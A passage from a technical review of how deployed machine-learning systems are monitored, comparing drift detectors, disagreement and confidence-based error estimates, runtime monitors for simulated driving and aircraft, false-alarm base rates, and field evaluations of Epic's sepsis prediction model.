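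Singh's tables show identical false-alarm counts with and without a Bonferroni correction for KS, LSDD and MMD at every batch size, although Singh concludes that the correction substantially reduced false alarms. The corrected significance level is also wrong, since 0.05/14 is 0.0036, not 0.007. The uncorrected counts for KS are suspiciously low. Fourteen independent tests at the 5% level would raise at least one alarm on about half of all days, or 15 in 30, so these results may already have included a correction. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about the correction's effect.

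MMD had few false alarms, but it never detected the change in age. Only one of the 14 features had changed, and with the default kernel the other 13 probably masked the change. KS had the best balance between detection and false alarms, although it is designed to detect changes in single features like this one.

Random samples from a fixed dataset are also a very easy test of whether a detector raises false alarms. Real traffic varies with the day of the week and the weather, and a detector can raise alarms over this ordinary variation, which Singh's simulation leaves out.

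### Whether drift predicts lost accuracy

Poenaru-Olaru, Cruz and colleagues (2024), in *McUDI*, tested drift detectors on two models used in IT operations, one that predicts which hard disks will fail and one that predicts which computing jobs will fail. They trained a model on each period, a week for disks and a day for jobs, and tested whether its error rate was significantly different in the next period. They also checked whether a drift detector that doesn't use labels would have flagged the same periods.

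The number of features that changed was not linked to degradation. Some periods in which the model got worse had fewer changed features than periods in which it did not. The KS test flagged most degraded periods, but it also flagged nearly all the others. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues tried to improve the test by applying it only to the features that mattered most to the model, a method they call McUDI.

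| Detector | Degraded periods flagged, disks | Stable periods flagged, disks | Degraded periods flagged, jobs | Stable periods flagged, jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS on all features | 72% | 91% | 90% | 100% |
| McUDI | 69% | 56% | 82% | 99% |

A useful detector flags a larger share of degraded periods than of stable ones. Only McUDI on the disk data did so, and the difference was modest. The percentages are rough because one kind of period was much rarer than the other. False alarms are unsurprising with so much data. The disk dataset has about seven million records for one year, or 135,000 a week. With two samples of that size, the KS test gives a significant result if the share of records at or below some value of a feature differs by half a percentage point.

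Most of these changes had little effect on the disk model. A model that was never retrained had an AUC of 0.90 for predicting failures, compared with 0.91 for one retrained every week. Retraining only after a McUDI alarm also gave 0.91, but the alarm occurred in 23.4 of 25 periods on average, so the method saved only about 6% of the labels. For the jobs, never retraining gave an AUC of 0.83 and retraining every day gave 0.87.

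An earlier comparison by the same group, *Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?* (Poenaru-Olaru, Cruz and colleagues, 2022), included detectors that monitor the error rate and therefore need labels. On artificial data with a sudden change, one of these, ADWIN, detected every change without delay or false alarms. The best detectors that don't need labels had false alarms in 10% to 41% of unchanged batches, and many others missed changes. When one class was twice as common as the other, ADWIN still had no false alarms but detected the changes much later.

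On two real datasets, most detectors of both kinds flagged every batch before the known change. One dataset covered electricity prices around the opening of a regional market, and ADWIN again made no errors on it. The other covered flight delays, which follow a different pattern from Friday to Sunday. Even the best result on the flight data, from ADWIN with one classifier, included a false alarm on one of the two days before the change. Two days are too few to estimate a false alarm rate, but the contrast with the artificial data suggests that performance on simulated changes is a poor guide to performance in use.

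### When responding to an alarm makes the model worse

Engineers may respond to drift by retraining the model automatically. Vaquet and Hinder (2026), in *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?*, tested this with models that keep learning from labelled data as it arrives. They generated 500 artificial streams of 1,000 cases for each of four tasks. In every stream, the relation between inputs and correct answers changed once, abruptly, near the middle. Each drift alarm reset the model, so it had to learn from scratch.

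The experiments combined three detectors with three kinds of model, giving 36 combinations of detector, model and task. More false alarms were associated with a higher error rate in 26 combinations and a lower one in two. Later detection was associated with a higher error rate in 23 combinations and a lower one in three.

Error rates also tended to be higher when there were more *correct* alarms. Of the 29 combinations that could be tested for this, 14 showed a statistically significant correlation, which was positive in 12 of those. Each stream contained only one change, so any further correct alarms reported the same change again, and each was followed by another reset. Causation may also run partly in the other direction, because a detector that monitors errors, such as ADWIN, can raise more alarms when the model is doing badly.

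Resetting helped on a task where the change reversed the correct answers, because almost everything the model had learned became wrong. On a task with a milder change, even a change detector with perfect timing gave about the same error rate as gradual learning without resets. Vaquet and Hinder cite earlier work on a related problem, in which errors rise but the best decision rule stays the same. For example, if the people who label the braking car's pictures become careless, the measured error rate rises even though the car's detector is as good as before, and retraining would discard knowledge that is still valid.

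These results come from artificial data, but they suggest that engineers should check a labelled sample after a drift alarm, before they retrain. Cao's monitor follows this approach by requesting labels when the inputs look unusual.

### Disagreement between versions of a model

*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* describes D3M, a monitor meant to react to harmful shifts and ignore harmless ones. If several versions of a model do equally well on old data but disagree about new inputs, the old data do not settle the correct answers for those inputs. The deployed version may therefore be wrong. The method has three steps:

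1. *Train.* Engineers give the model a special last layer. For each input, this layer outputs a range of plausible scores for every possible answer, where an ordinary model would output a single score. Averaging over the range gives the model's ordinary prediction, and random draws from it give alternative predictions.
2. *Calibrate.* The engineers take a random batch of old inputs that they did not use for training. They draw 5,000 sets of alternative predictions for the batch and calculate how often each set differs from the ordinary predictions. They keep the largest of these 5,000 disagreement rates, then repeat the procedure for 1,000 batches.
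3. *Compare in use.* They calculate the largest disagreement rate for a batch of recent inputs in the same way. If it is higher than 90% of the calibration values, they raise an alarm.

For example, suppose the largest disagreement rate was below 14% in 90% of the calibration batches. If a batch from a foggy week has a rate of 22%, the monitor raises an alarm. The comparison does not need labels or the original training data. Even if the inputs have not changed, about one batch in ten will cause a false alarm, so a manufacturer that tested a batch every day would have about three a month.

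The paper tested D3M on three datasets in which the model was known to do worse on the new data. The heart disease data came from new hospitals, the photographs from a new collection similar to the old one, and the tissue slides from a hospital with different staining and imaging. The table shows how often D3M raised an alarm for batches of different sizes.

| New data | 10 inputs | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
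|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records | 38% | 25% | 69% | 93% | 99% |
| Photographs | 40% | 45% | 74% | 91% | 99% |
| Tissue slides | 89% | 93% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

D3M outperformed drift detectors on the photographs. With 50 photographs, a kernel distance raised an alarm 5% of the time, and a classifier trained to tell old from new did so 4% of the time. Both rates are below the 10% expected by chance, because the new photographs look almost the same as the old ones. Detectron, an older disagreement method, detected the shift 83% of the time, but it must train more models during use and needs the original training data. On the heart disease records, however, the classifier detected the shift in 98% of batches of 50, far more than D3M did.

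The reported detection rates are probably optimistic. The researchers chose D3M's settings partly by how well it detected the harmful shifts, but a manufacturer can't tune a monitor on a shift that hasn't happened yet. They also counted only runs with a false alarm rate below 10% on unchanged data, and repeated the experiment until they had ten such runs for each result. Some settings can make the monitor raise an alarm for every batch. The results varied widely even among the selected runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points for batches of 50 heart disease records.

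D3M was also tested on more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals, with a model that predicts death within 14 days. When the model was trained on patients from before 2018 and applied to later ones, its performance hardly changed up to 2021, and D3M raised few false alarms. In another test, the model was trained on patients aged 18 to 52 and applied to groups with a growing share of patients over 85. Its performance clearly fell, and D3M and all the competing methods detected the shift. This was an easy case, since 7.8% of the older patients died within 14 days, compared with 0.8% of the younger ones. The test over time is more informative because it shows that D3M can raise few false alarms during several years of ordinary change.

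The mathematical guarantees for D3M assume that the correct answer for a given input stays the same. They also apply to an idealised version that searches through all models that do well on the old data, whereas the practical version relies on random draws from one layer. Even in the idealised version, a harmful shift raises the alarm hardly more often than chance if the alternative models disagree as much about old inputs as about new ones, regardless of the number of inputs. A more accurate original model makes this failure less likely, because fewer alternatives can match it while disagreeing with it on old data. The monitor also cannot detect errors that all the models share.

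### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Confidence-based methods use the model's own scores to estimate its error rate, which drift and disagreement alarms do not provide. NannyML offers such estimates as a standard function. Suppose the detector was wrong on 2% of the test pictures, and its average confidence has fallen from 97% in testing to 93% in use.

- *Average confidence* takes the scores at face value. The estimated error rate is 100% − 93% = 7%.
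- *Difference of confidences* adds the fall in confidence to the known test error. The estimate is 2% + (97% − 93%) = 6%.
- *Average thresholded confidence* is the method of Garg and colleagues, which counts the new pictures below a confidence threshold.

Engineers often first calibrate the scores with temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw outputs by a constant chosen so that average confidence matches accuracy on labelled test data.

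Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, tested these estimates on 197 shifts in image classification. Most were artificial corruptions, such as noise, and seven were collections of skin photographs from other institutions. Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, used real recordings from a coastal radar in China. They trained each of eight detectors on one recording from a three-day period and applied it to the other 70, in which sea conditions varied. The table shows the average gap between the estimated and true accuracy or error rate.

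| Method | Image classification | Radar, target or no target |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 7.3 points (after temperature scaling) | 32.2 points |
| Difference of confidences | 10.4 points | 31.5 points |
| Average thresholded confidence | 4.4 points | 27.1 points |

The averages are not directly comparable, because Zang and colleagues grouped the recordings by true error rate and gave each group equal weight, so that recordings on which the detector did badly counted as much as the more common easy ones. This weighting is appropriate for a warning signal, which is most needed when the model is doing badly. The estimates were worst in those cases, because the detectors remained confident in many of their wrong answers. A manufacturer relying on the estimates would have believed that a badly degraded detector was still fairly accurate.

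A model trained mostly on common classes also tends to be overconfident about them and underconfident about rare ones, and a single correction for all classes can't fix both. When Li and colleagues applied a model to images from only its two rarest classes, the average error of the estimates rose to 27 points. Calibrating each class separately reduced it to 21.7. Over all 197 shifts, separate calibration reduced the error of thresholded confidence from 4.4 to 3.5 points, and to 2.9 when combined with temperature scaling. This matters for the braking car if pedestrians were rare in its training pictures and it moves to a district where they are common.

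Zang and colleagues propose estimating a detector's error rate from its mix of answers instead of from confidence alone. Suppose 10% of the training examples were targets, but the detector now reports a target in 40% of cases. If targets are no more common than before, at least 30% of its answers must be wrong. Their method uses optimal transport to calculate the smallest amount of probability that would have to move between answers for the detector's outputs to match the training mix. The estimates were off by an average of 3.8 points, or 2.2 for a version that uses a threshold to limit the effect of unusual outputs. With five classes instead of two, these errors rose to 9.5 and 6.2 points, while the confidence-based methods were off by 31 to 38.

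The improvement depends on the mix of targets staying stable, which is plausible for recordings from one site over three days. If the braking car moved to a district with more pedestrians, the method would count some of the additional correct detections as errors. It would also miss errors that cancel out, such as ten missed pedestrians and ten false detections of pedestrians, which together leave the mix unchanged.

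### The signals compared

The last row of the table uses the earlier calculation of how many labels a single test needs.

| Signal | Detects | Misses | Needs | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population stability index | Large changes in one feature | Changed correct answers, new combinations of features | Reference bins and a threshold suited to the batch size | With a threshold of 0.2, 30 days in 30 at 50 samples a day and 1.6 at 200 |
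| Kolmogorov-Smirnov test | Even small changes in one feature, given enough data | Changed correct answers, new combinations of features | Reference values | Under one day in 30 in simulation, but 91% to 100% of stable periods in IT operations |
| Kernel distance (MMD) | Changes in combinations of features | Changes in one feature among many, subtle changes in images | Reference inputs and a suitable kernel | Under one day in 30 in simulation |
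| Classifier for old and new inputs | Changes that clearly separate old inputs from new | Small changes | Reference inputs and a new classifier for each batch | Three days in 30 at 50 samples a day, 0.4 at 200 |
| Disagreement (D3M) | Inputs for which the old data leave the answer open | Errors shared by all versions, changed correct answers | A special last layer, careful tuning and batches of 100 to 200 inputs | About one unchanged batch in ten by design, more if badly tuned |
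| Confidence-based estimates | Inputs about which the model is unsure | Confident errors, which are common in badly degraded models | Labelled test data and calibrated scores | Depend on the alarm limit, with typical estimation errors of 4 to 10 points on images and about 30 on radar |
| Mix of answers (optimal transport) | A model that gives one answer too often | Errors that cancel out | A stable mix of classes | Likely whenever the true mix changes |
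| Error rate on a labelled sample | Any sufficiently large rise in the component's error rate | Small rises, and system failures that the error rate does not reflect | About 390 random labelled inputs to detect a rise from 2% to 4% | 5% for a single test, or another rate chosen in advance |

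## Experiments on monitors that judge single inputs

The drift, disagreement and confidence signals described so far need many inputs, so an alarm may come days after the detector starts to fail. An input monitor has to react to one picture, or the last few, in time for the car to respond.

### What the monitors measure

Most designs calculate a score for each input and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold that engineers set on normal data. The score can come from several sources:

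- *Distance from the training data.* Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, use a simple version. They measure each picture's brightness, colour saturation, amount of edges and entropy (how varied its pixels are), and reject it if any of these is more extreme than in nearly all training pictures.
- *Reconstruction error.* An autoencoder is a network that compresses a picture into a few numbers and then rebuilds it. If engineers train it only on sunny roads, it rebuilds sunny roads well and snowy ones badly. The score is the average squared difference between the original pixels and the rebuilt ones.
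- *Uncertainty.* Engineers train several copies of the model from different random starting points, and the score is the spread of their answers. Another version, Monte Carlo dropout, runs a single model several times with random parts of it switched off.
- *Internal activations.* The monitor compares the numbers inside the model with those from past decisions, as in the boxes of Bensalem and colleagues.
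- *Consistency.* The monitor applies rules about sensors or time. For example, radar and camera should report the same objects, and a pedestrian should not vanish for one picture and then reappear.

### What the system does after an alarm

He, Schumann and Yu (2022), in *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, designed a monitor for an aircraft that steers itself along a runway in a flight simulator. A neural network estimates from camera pictures how far the aircraft is from the centre line and which way it is pointing. If the monitor finds a serious violation, the system switches from the network to a fallback, which can be a simple calculation of position from speed and heading, or stopping the aircraft and contacting a remote operator. One rule raises an alarm only if a large heading error lasts more than ten seconds, because the steering corrects brief errors.

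The braking car can't wait ten seconds. Stopping from 70 km/h at 6 m/s² takes it more than three seconds. A backup that is already running, such as braking on radar alone, can take over at once, whereas a human driver first has to notice and understand the warning. Slowing down gives every other response more time, but it helps only if the alarm comes early enough.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

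Engineers may want a monitor to detect inputs unlike the training data, which researchers call *out-of-distribution detection*, or to detect inputs on which the model is wrong. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, illustrate the difference with a traffic-sign detector built for Europe. The detector may encounter a Chinese sign, which is outside its operating conditions, or a rare European sign that hardly appears in its training data. It may also have failed to learn a particular sign because of how engineers trained it. A monitor for unfamiliar inputs could catch the first two problems, but it has no basis for rejecting the sign the detector failed to learn if that sign is common in the training data.

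In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) measured how many of a network's errors a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would catch. They paired each of three standard image collections with nine kinds of unfamiliar images and tested two networks on every pairing, which gave 54 scenarios. Some unfamiliar images showed objects that the network had no category for. Others were brightened, blurred, pixelated or changed slightly to fool the network. The researchers knew which images were unfamiliar, so they could simulate the perfect detector.

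This perfect detector missed more than 7% of the errors in most scenarios with new kinds of object, which were the easiest case, and it missed more with altered images. The test also favoured the detector, because the network was bound to be wrong about every object it had no category for. Such objects would be rarer in ordinary use, so a larger share of the errors would occur on familiar inputs.

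The perfect detector also rejected many correct answers. When Guérin and colleagues doubled the brightness of the images in one collection, the network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%. A monitor that rejected all of them would discard about four correct answers for every wrong one.

They then compared six real monitors. The one that caught the most errors, a box method called Outside-the-Box, did not stand out when they scored the monitors on detecting unfamiliar images. A manufacturer that chose a monitor by its score on unfamiliar images could therefore choose the wrong one. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) also defines a good monitor as one that rejects wrong predictions and accepts correct ones, whether or not the input is familiar.

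Dario and colleagues applied this standard to a network that finds the runway in pictures taken from a landing aircraft. They tested three monitors on 2,212 artificial pictures. The first checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the operating conditions, the second used the four image properties described above, and the third drew boxes around the network's internal activations. The network was wrong on 20% of the pictures. The percentages below are calculated from the published results.

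| Monitor | Wrong outputs rejected | Correct outputs rejected | Alarms that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 23% | 20% | 22% |
| Image properties | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| Internal activations | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 24% |

Dario and colleagues note that the monitors complement each other, because together they caught almost as many errors as the sum of what each caught alone. But the false alarms also added up. Only 24% of the three monitors' combined rejections were correct, compared with 20% for rejecting pictures at random. This comparison is a little unfair to the first monitor, because it is reasonable to reject a picture from outside the operating conditions even if the network is right about it. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many pictures for use in safety-critical systems.

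They also added fog, blur, noise and brightness to the pictures. With slight noise, the image-property monitor caught every error, but only because it rejected almost every picture. With heavy noise, the network was wrong on 82% of the pictures, and the activation monitor caught only about 6% of these errors. Dario and colleagues explain that a monitor tied so closely to the network is sensitive to the same disturbances. They recommend filtering out clearly unusual pictures first and using the activation monitor on the rest.

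### Predicting failures in simulated driving

A wrong output does not always lead to a system failure, so other researchers test whether monitors can predict the failure itself. In *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco and Calzana (2019) built SelfOracle, a monitor that uses an autoencoder's reconstruction error, averaged over several images to smooth out brief jumps. They trained three steering networks in sunny weather, then tested them on three simulated tracks in sun, rain, snow, fog and darkness. They counted a collision or leaving the road as a failure.

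The researchers divided the recorded drives into windows of about three seconds. An alarm counted as a success only if it came in the window that ended more than four seconds before a failure. The best version predicted 405 of 526 failures, or 77%. It also raised 1,027 false alarms in the changed weather, so only 28% of its alarms there were correct.

The paper's introduction reports the 77% alongside a false alarm rate of 1% in normal conditions, but in its detailed results the monitor raised false alarms in about 5% of windows in sunny weather and 12% in changed weather. At 5%, a car would have a false alarm about once a minute. A stricter threshold reduced the rates to 0.2% and 5%, but the monitor then predicted only 56% of failures.

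SelfOracle's performance hardly fell when the researchers required a warning six seconds ahead. They advise caution about this result, because the bad weather increased gradually and was present for much of each drive. The monitor may have detected the weather rather than the approaching failure, in which case the result is weak evidence of how early it would detect a sudden hazard.

Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, compared SelfOracle with monitors that measure uncertainty and with ThirdEye, which monitors the parts of the picture that most influence the steering. They used 265 failures from earlier simulations with one kind of steering network. Some failures occurred in extreme bad weather, some in moderate bad weather, and some in sunshine with deliberately defective networks. The table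 averages the results over these three groups.

| Monitor | Failures predicted 1 second ahead | 2 seconds | 3 seconds | Alarms that were real, 3 seconds ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 copies of the network | 100% | 99% | 84% | 89% |
| 10 copies | 100% | 98% | 88% | 77% |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 32 runs | 98% | 95% | 83% | 34% |
| SelfOracle | 94% | 79% | 64% | 53% |
| ThirdEye | 93% | 89% | 82% | 24% |

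The defective networks show that outputs can be wrong even when inputs are familiar. They drove in the same sunny weather as in training, so little in the pictures was unfamiliar enough to trigger SelfOracle. It predicted only 41% of these failures three seconds ahead, whereas ten copies of the network predicted 87%. Even fifty copies were fast enough for the braking car, taking about 18 of the 100 milliseconds it has per picture.

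These results are probably optimistic, because Grewal and colleagues report each monitor at the threshold that gave the best score on the test failures. They also estimated false alarms from only one normal sunny drive per group.

*EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) tested a harder case, using Apollo, a complete open-source driving program, in two simulated situations. Other cars cut in on a highway in the first, and Apollo's car crossed an intersection without the protection of a traffic signal in the second. The monitor combines the outputs of Apollo's perception, prediction, planning and control over the last ten time steps to estimate whether a collision will occur within three seconds. The table shows the share of these dangerous moments that each monitor detected, with thresholds set to give false alarms in 5% or 1% of safe moments.

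| Monitor | Highway, 5% | Highway, 1% | Intersection, 5% | Intersection, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined signals | 47% | 18% | 76% | 54% |
| SelfOracle | 31% | 8% | 53% | 24% |
| Calculated time to collision | 23% | 0% | 22% | 2% |

SelfOracle did much worse here than in the earlier experiments. One likely reason is that the scenarios varied the positions, speeds and timing of other vehicles instead of the weather, so dangerous images did not look unusual. Even the combined monitor missed more than half of the dangerous moments on the highway. Cheng and colleagues based the three-second horizon on studies of seat belts that tighten before a crash, and they note that three seconds may not be enough to prevent one.

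A monitor that looks further ahead allows more time to respond, but its predictions are less certain. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) varied the horizon, or number of steps ahead, of a monitor that rejects actions that would make the trip impossible to complete. In runs without faults, the rate of needless rejections rose from 1% at one step to 11% at six, then fell to 2% at eight. The paper recommends four steps, where the rate was 8%. Its success rates are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests about six runs per setting, too few to identify the best horizon.

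### Why most alarms are false when failures are rare

In these experiments, Apollo collided in 25% of the highway test runs and 52% of the intersection runs. Failures are much rarer in real use, so a larger share of alarms would be false even if the monitor worked equally well.

Suppose the braking car's detector fails in one of 1,000 encounters, and the monitor catches 90% of failures with a false alarm rate of 1%. In a million encounters:

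- The detector fails 1,000 times, and the monitor catches 900 of these failures.
- The detector works 999,000 times, and the monitor raises 9,990 false alarms.

The share of alarms that are real is therefore 900 / (900 + 9,990), or about 8%. In general, if p is the failure rate, r the share of failures caught and f the false alarm rate,

share of alarms that are real = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f).

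| Detector fails in | Real alarms, with r = 90% and f = 1% |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 encounters | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 48% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% |

When the detector fails less often, a larger share of the monitor's alarms are false. If the detector fails on one input in 1,000 and the monitor catches 90% of those failures, engineers would have to cut the monitor's false alarm rate from 1% to 0.09% for half of its alarms to be real.

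The same formula shows how much smaller the share of real alarms in the simulations would be if failures were rarer. In Stocco and Calzana's simulation with changed weather, about one window in 17 came before a failure, and 28% of alarms were real. If only one window in 1,000 came before a failure, about 0.6% of the same monitor's alarms would be real. In the intersection test at the stricter threshold, 79% of the combined monitor's alarms were real. If only one moment in 1,000 were dangerous, the share would be about 4%.

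The unit of the false alarm rate matters as well. A rate of 1% per encounter means one false alarm in 100 encounters, but at ten pictures a second, a rate of 1% per picture means 360 false alarms an hour. A driver would find that intolerable, even though the alarms may come in clusters because consecutive pictures are similar.

One remedy is to require several warnings in a row. Cheng and colleagues tried this at the 5% threshold on the highway. When a single warning was enough, SelfOracle detected 97% of the collisions and the combined monitor 81%. When they required ten in a row, SelfOracle detected 12% and the combined monitor 35%. For the braking car, ten pictures would also take a second, and at 70 km/h it travels 19 metres in that time.

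### What a false alarm costs

Whether 8% is good enough depends on how the car responds. Eleven needless responses for each failure caught may be acceptable if the car lifts off the accelerator for a moment, but probably not if it brakes hard.

Suppose braking prevents a collision every time the monitor catches a failure. In the example, the car brakes needlessly 9,990 times to prevent 900 collisions. Braking on every alarm then does more harm than good if more than 9% of the needless stops cause an equally serious collision, for example with a car behind. If the detector fails in only one of 100,000 encounters, that threshold falls to 0.09%. Improving the detector can therefore make a previously worthwhile response harmful.

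Researchers disagree about how serious a false alarm is in driving. Stocco and Calzana describe false alarms as uncomfortable but not dangerous, and Grewal and colleagues rank monitors by a score that gives much more weight to catching failures than to avoiding false alarms. Borg and colleagues, who made SMIRK, rated ghost braking as a hazard. Treating false alarms as minor may be reasonable if an alarm only warns the driver, but not if it triggers ghost braking.

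Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, calculated the balance for simulated robot arms. They saved the state of the simulation at many points during each task, then restarted it from those points to compare carrying on with a scripted recovery movement. They also calculated the cost of stopping and starting again. Stopping pays only if the false alarm rate is below

f* = p / (1 − p) × (average saving per failure) / (extra cost of a false alarm),

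where the average saving counts failures without an alarm as zero. The extra cost covers the needless reset and the new attempt, which may also fail.

In one test set, the robot failed in 66 of 481 attempts. Yet across the two main test sets, even a monitor that recognised every failure immediately would have helped only if its false alarm rate stayed below a limit of 2.0% to 3.3%. A real monitor that engineers had set for a 5% false alarm rate did worse than never intervening. These limits do not apply directly to cars, because the robot's failures wasted only time, while a missed pedestrian may die. But the results show that a monitor can predict failures well and still make the system worse.

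The available response also limits how many failures an alarm can prevent. Only 14 of the 66 failures included a saved point from which carrying on had a roughly even chance of success, by a cautious estimate. Adding the recovery movement raised the number to 34, but in some other conditions the same movement made success less likely than carrying on.

### Testing the monitor itself

A component test of the monitor should measure how many of the model's real errors it catches and how many correct outputs it rejects. Guérin and colleagues note that the ideal monitor depends on the model, because different models make different errors. Engineers therefore need to repeat the test whenever they retrain the model, even if the monitor has not changed. Under the zero-failure bound, they need about 3,300 independent encounters without a false alarm to show that the false alarm rate is below 0.09%.

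Simulation can help find a monitor's weak points. Cheng and colleagues generated new simulated runs from earlier ones, favouring small variations where the monitor had made large errors. They then retrained the monitor on the results and repeated the process. On dangerous scenarios that the original monitor had missed, their method scored up to 9.7 percentage points higher than the best alternative way of choosing runs, on a measure that combines missed failures and false alarms.

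A system test must also include the system's response to an alarm. Stocco and Calzana ran their monitor on recordings and left the car's reaction to future work. Grewal and colleagues likewise counted alarms before failures that had already happened, so neither study measured how many failures the alarms would have prevented. In a closed loop, the car slows after an alarm, which changes the next pictures and may cause further alarms or end them too soon. Engineers should compare complete drives with the monitor on and off, counting collisions, needless stops and any new failures that the fallback causes.

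The threshold can also become outdated after release. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) describes a monitor for robot arms that keeps learning during use, with a target false alarm rate of 10%. In simulation, the rate stayed between 8% and 9% in most tests but rose to between 19% and 37% when several changes occurred together and failures became frequent. In one set of tasks, the monitor flagged 94% of failures when it updated the threshold only after successful attempts, but 29% when it updated after every attempt, probably because the failures had raised the threshold. A robot's maker can usually see whether a task succeeded, but to update only after successful encounters, the braking car's maker would need to know which pedestrians the detector had missed.

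## Field studies of deployed medical and driving systems

The monitors in those experiments ran on recordings or in simulators, where researchers know the correct answers and nobody acts on an alarm. In a hospital, doctors treat the patients the software flags, and the labels depend on what staff order and write down. The results of field studies therefore depend partly on how the researchers counted.

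### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a model that repeatedly scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) compares the model's scores with the outcomes of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 of random guessing. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. About one in eight flagged patients had sepsis.

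Epic disputed these findings. According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company objected that the researchers had chosen a low alert threshold and had not tuned the model as a hospital would. The model had flagged 183 sepsis patients who had not received antibiotics in time. The researchers pointed out that these were only 7% of the sepsis cases, whereas Epic argued that doctors might otherwise have missed them. The two sides also labelled sepsis cases differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers criticises Epic's definition of sepsis, which relied on billing codes alone, as imprecise.

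In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) examined 77,582 stays at the same hospital, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They calculated the model's performance three times, each time leaving out more of the later scores.

| Scores included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
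| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, sepsis was about as common among flagged patients as among all patients, so the alerts were no better than chance. The model uses antibiotic orders as an input. In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the definition of sepsis, so a high score often reflected what doctors already suspected.

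Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed it through 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, while the first version ran in the background. The second version's AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first. At thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% of those flagged by the first version.

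The threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was a score of 14 at one health system and 37 at another, so a hospital can't rely on another's threshold. The model did worst at two specialist centres, where patients were more complex and sepsis tended to begin later. If a hospital starts to admit more such patients, the model's AUC there may therefore fall even though the model hasn't changed.

The results also leave out 10% to 30% of the sepsis patients at each system. These patients met the definition within an hour of arrival, before the hospital had a blood count, and the model gives no reliable score without one.

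### Different labels and different units

In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested the second version in silent mode, with its scores hidden from doctors. They applied three standard definitions of sepsis to the same 198,494 hospital visits.

| Definition | Sepsis cases | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Adult Sepsis Event, for public health statistics | 3,881 | 0.85 |
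| Sepsis-3, for clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1, for hospital quality reports | 2,366 | 0.94 |

A hospital that changed its definition could thus raise or lower the AUC by up to 0.09 without any change in the model or the patients. With the definitions fixed, Dutta and colleagues found no drift in the weekly results over about five and a half months.

Even a consistent definition may put the onset of sepsis too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians reviewed eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics seven hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. In most studies, an alert two hours before the patient meets the definition counts as early, but these clinicians would already have wanted to treat the patient.

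The result also depends on whether researchers evaluate whole hospital stays or single scores. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports both evaluations for 31,951 stays, again in silent mode. For whole stays, the AUC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. For single scores, where a correct alert had to come in the eight hours before sepsis, the AUC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. Wong and colleagues found a smaller gap with locally tuned versions, which had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.85 for single scores with a 12-hour window.

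Hospitals often mute alerts for a patient after the first one. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours, the AUC for single scores fell to 0.53, barely better than chance. They suggest that early false alerts had muted later ones that would have come closer to the onset of sepsis. A setting in the surrounding software can therefore make the same model less useful.

### When treatment changes the label

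Once doctors see a model's scores, their response can change the outcomes that researchers use to judge it. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Without treatment, 30 of the flagged patients would deteriorate, and the model misses ten others who do deteriorate. If doctors treat the flagged patients and prevent half of the 30 cases, the records will show only 15 cases among them. The share of correct alerts then appears to fall from 30% to 15%, and the share of cases caught from 75% to 60%, although the model is as accurate as before.

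Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, propose correcting for the cases that treatment prevented:

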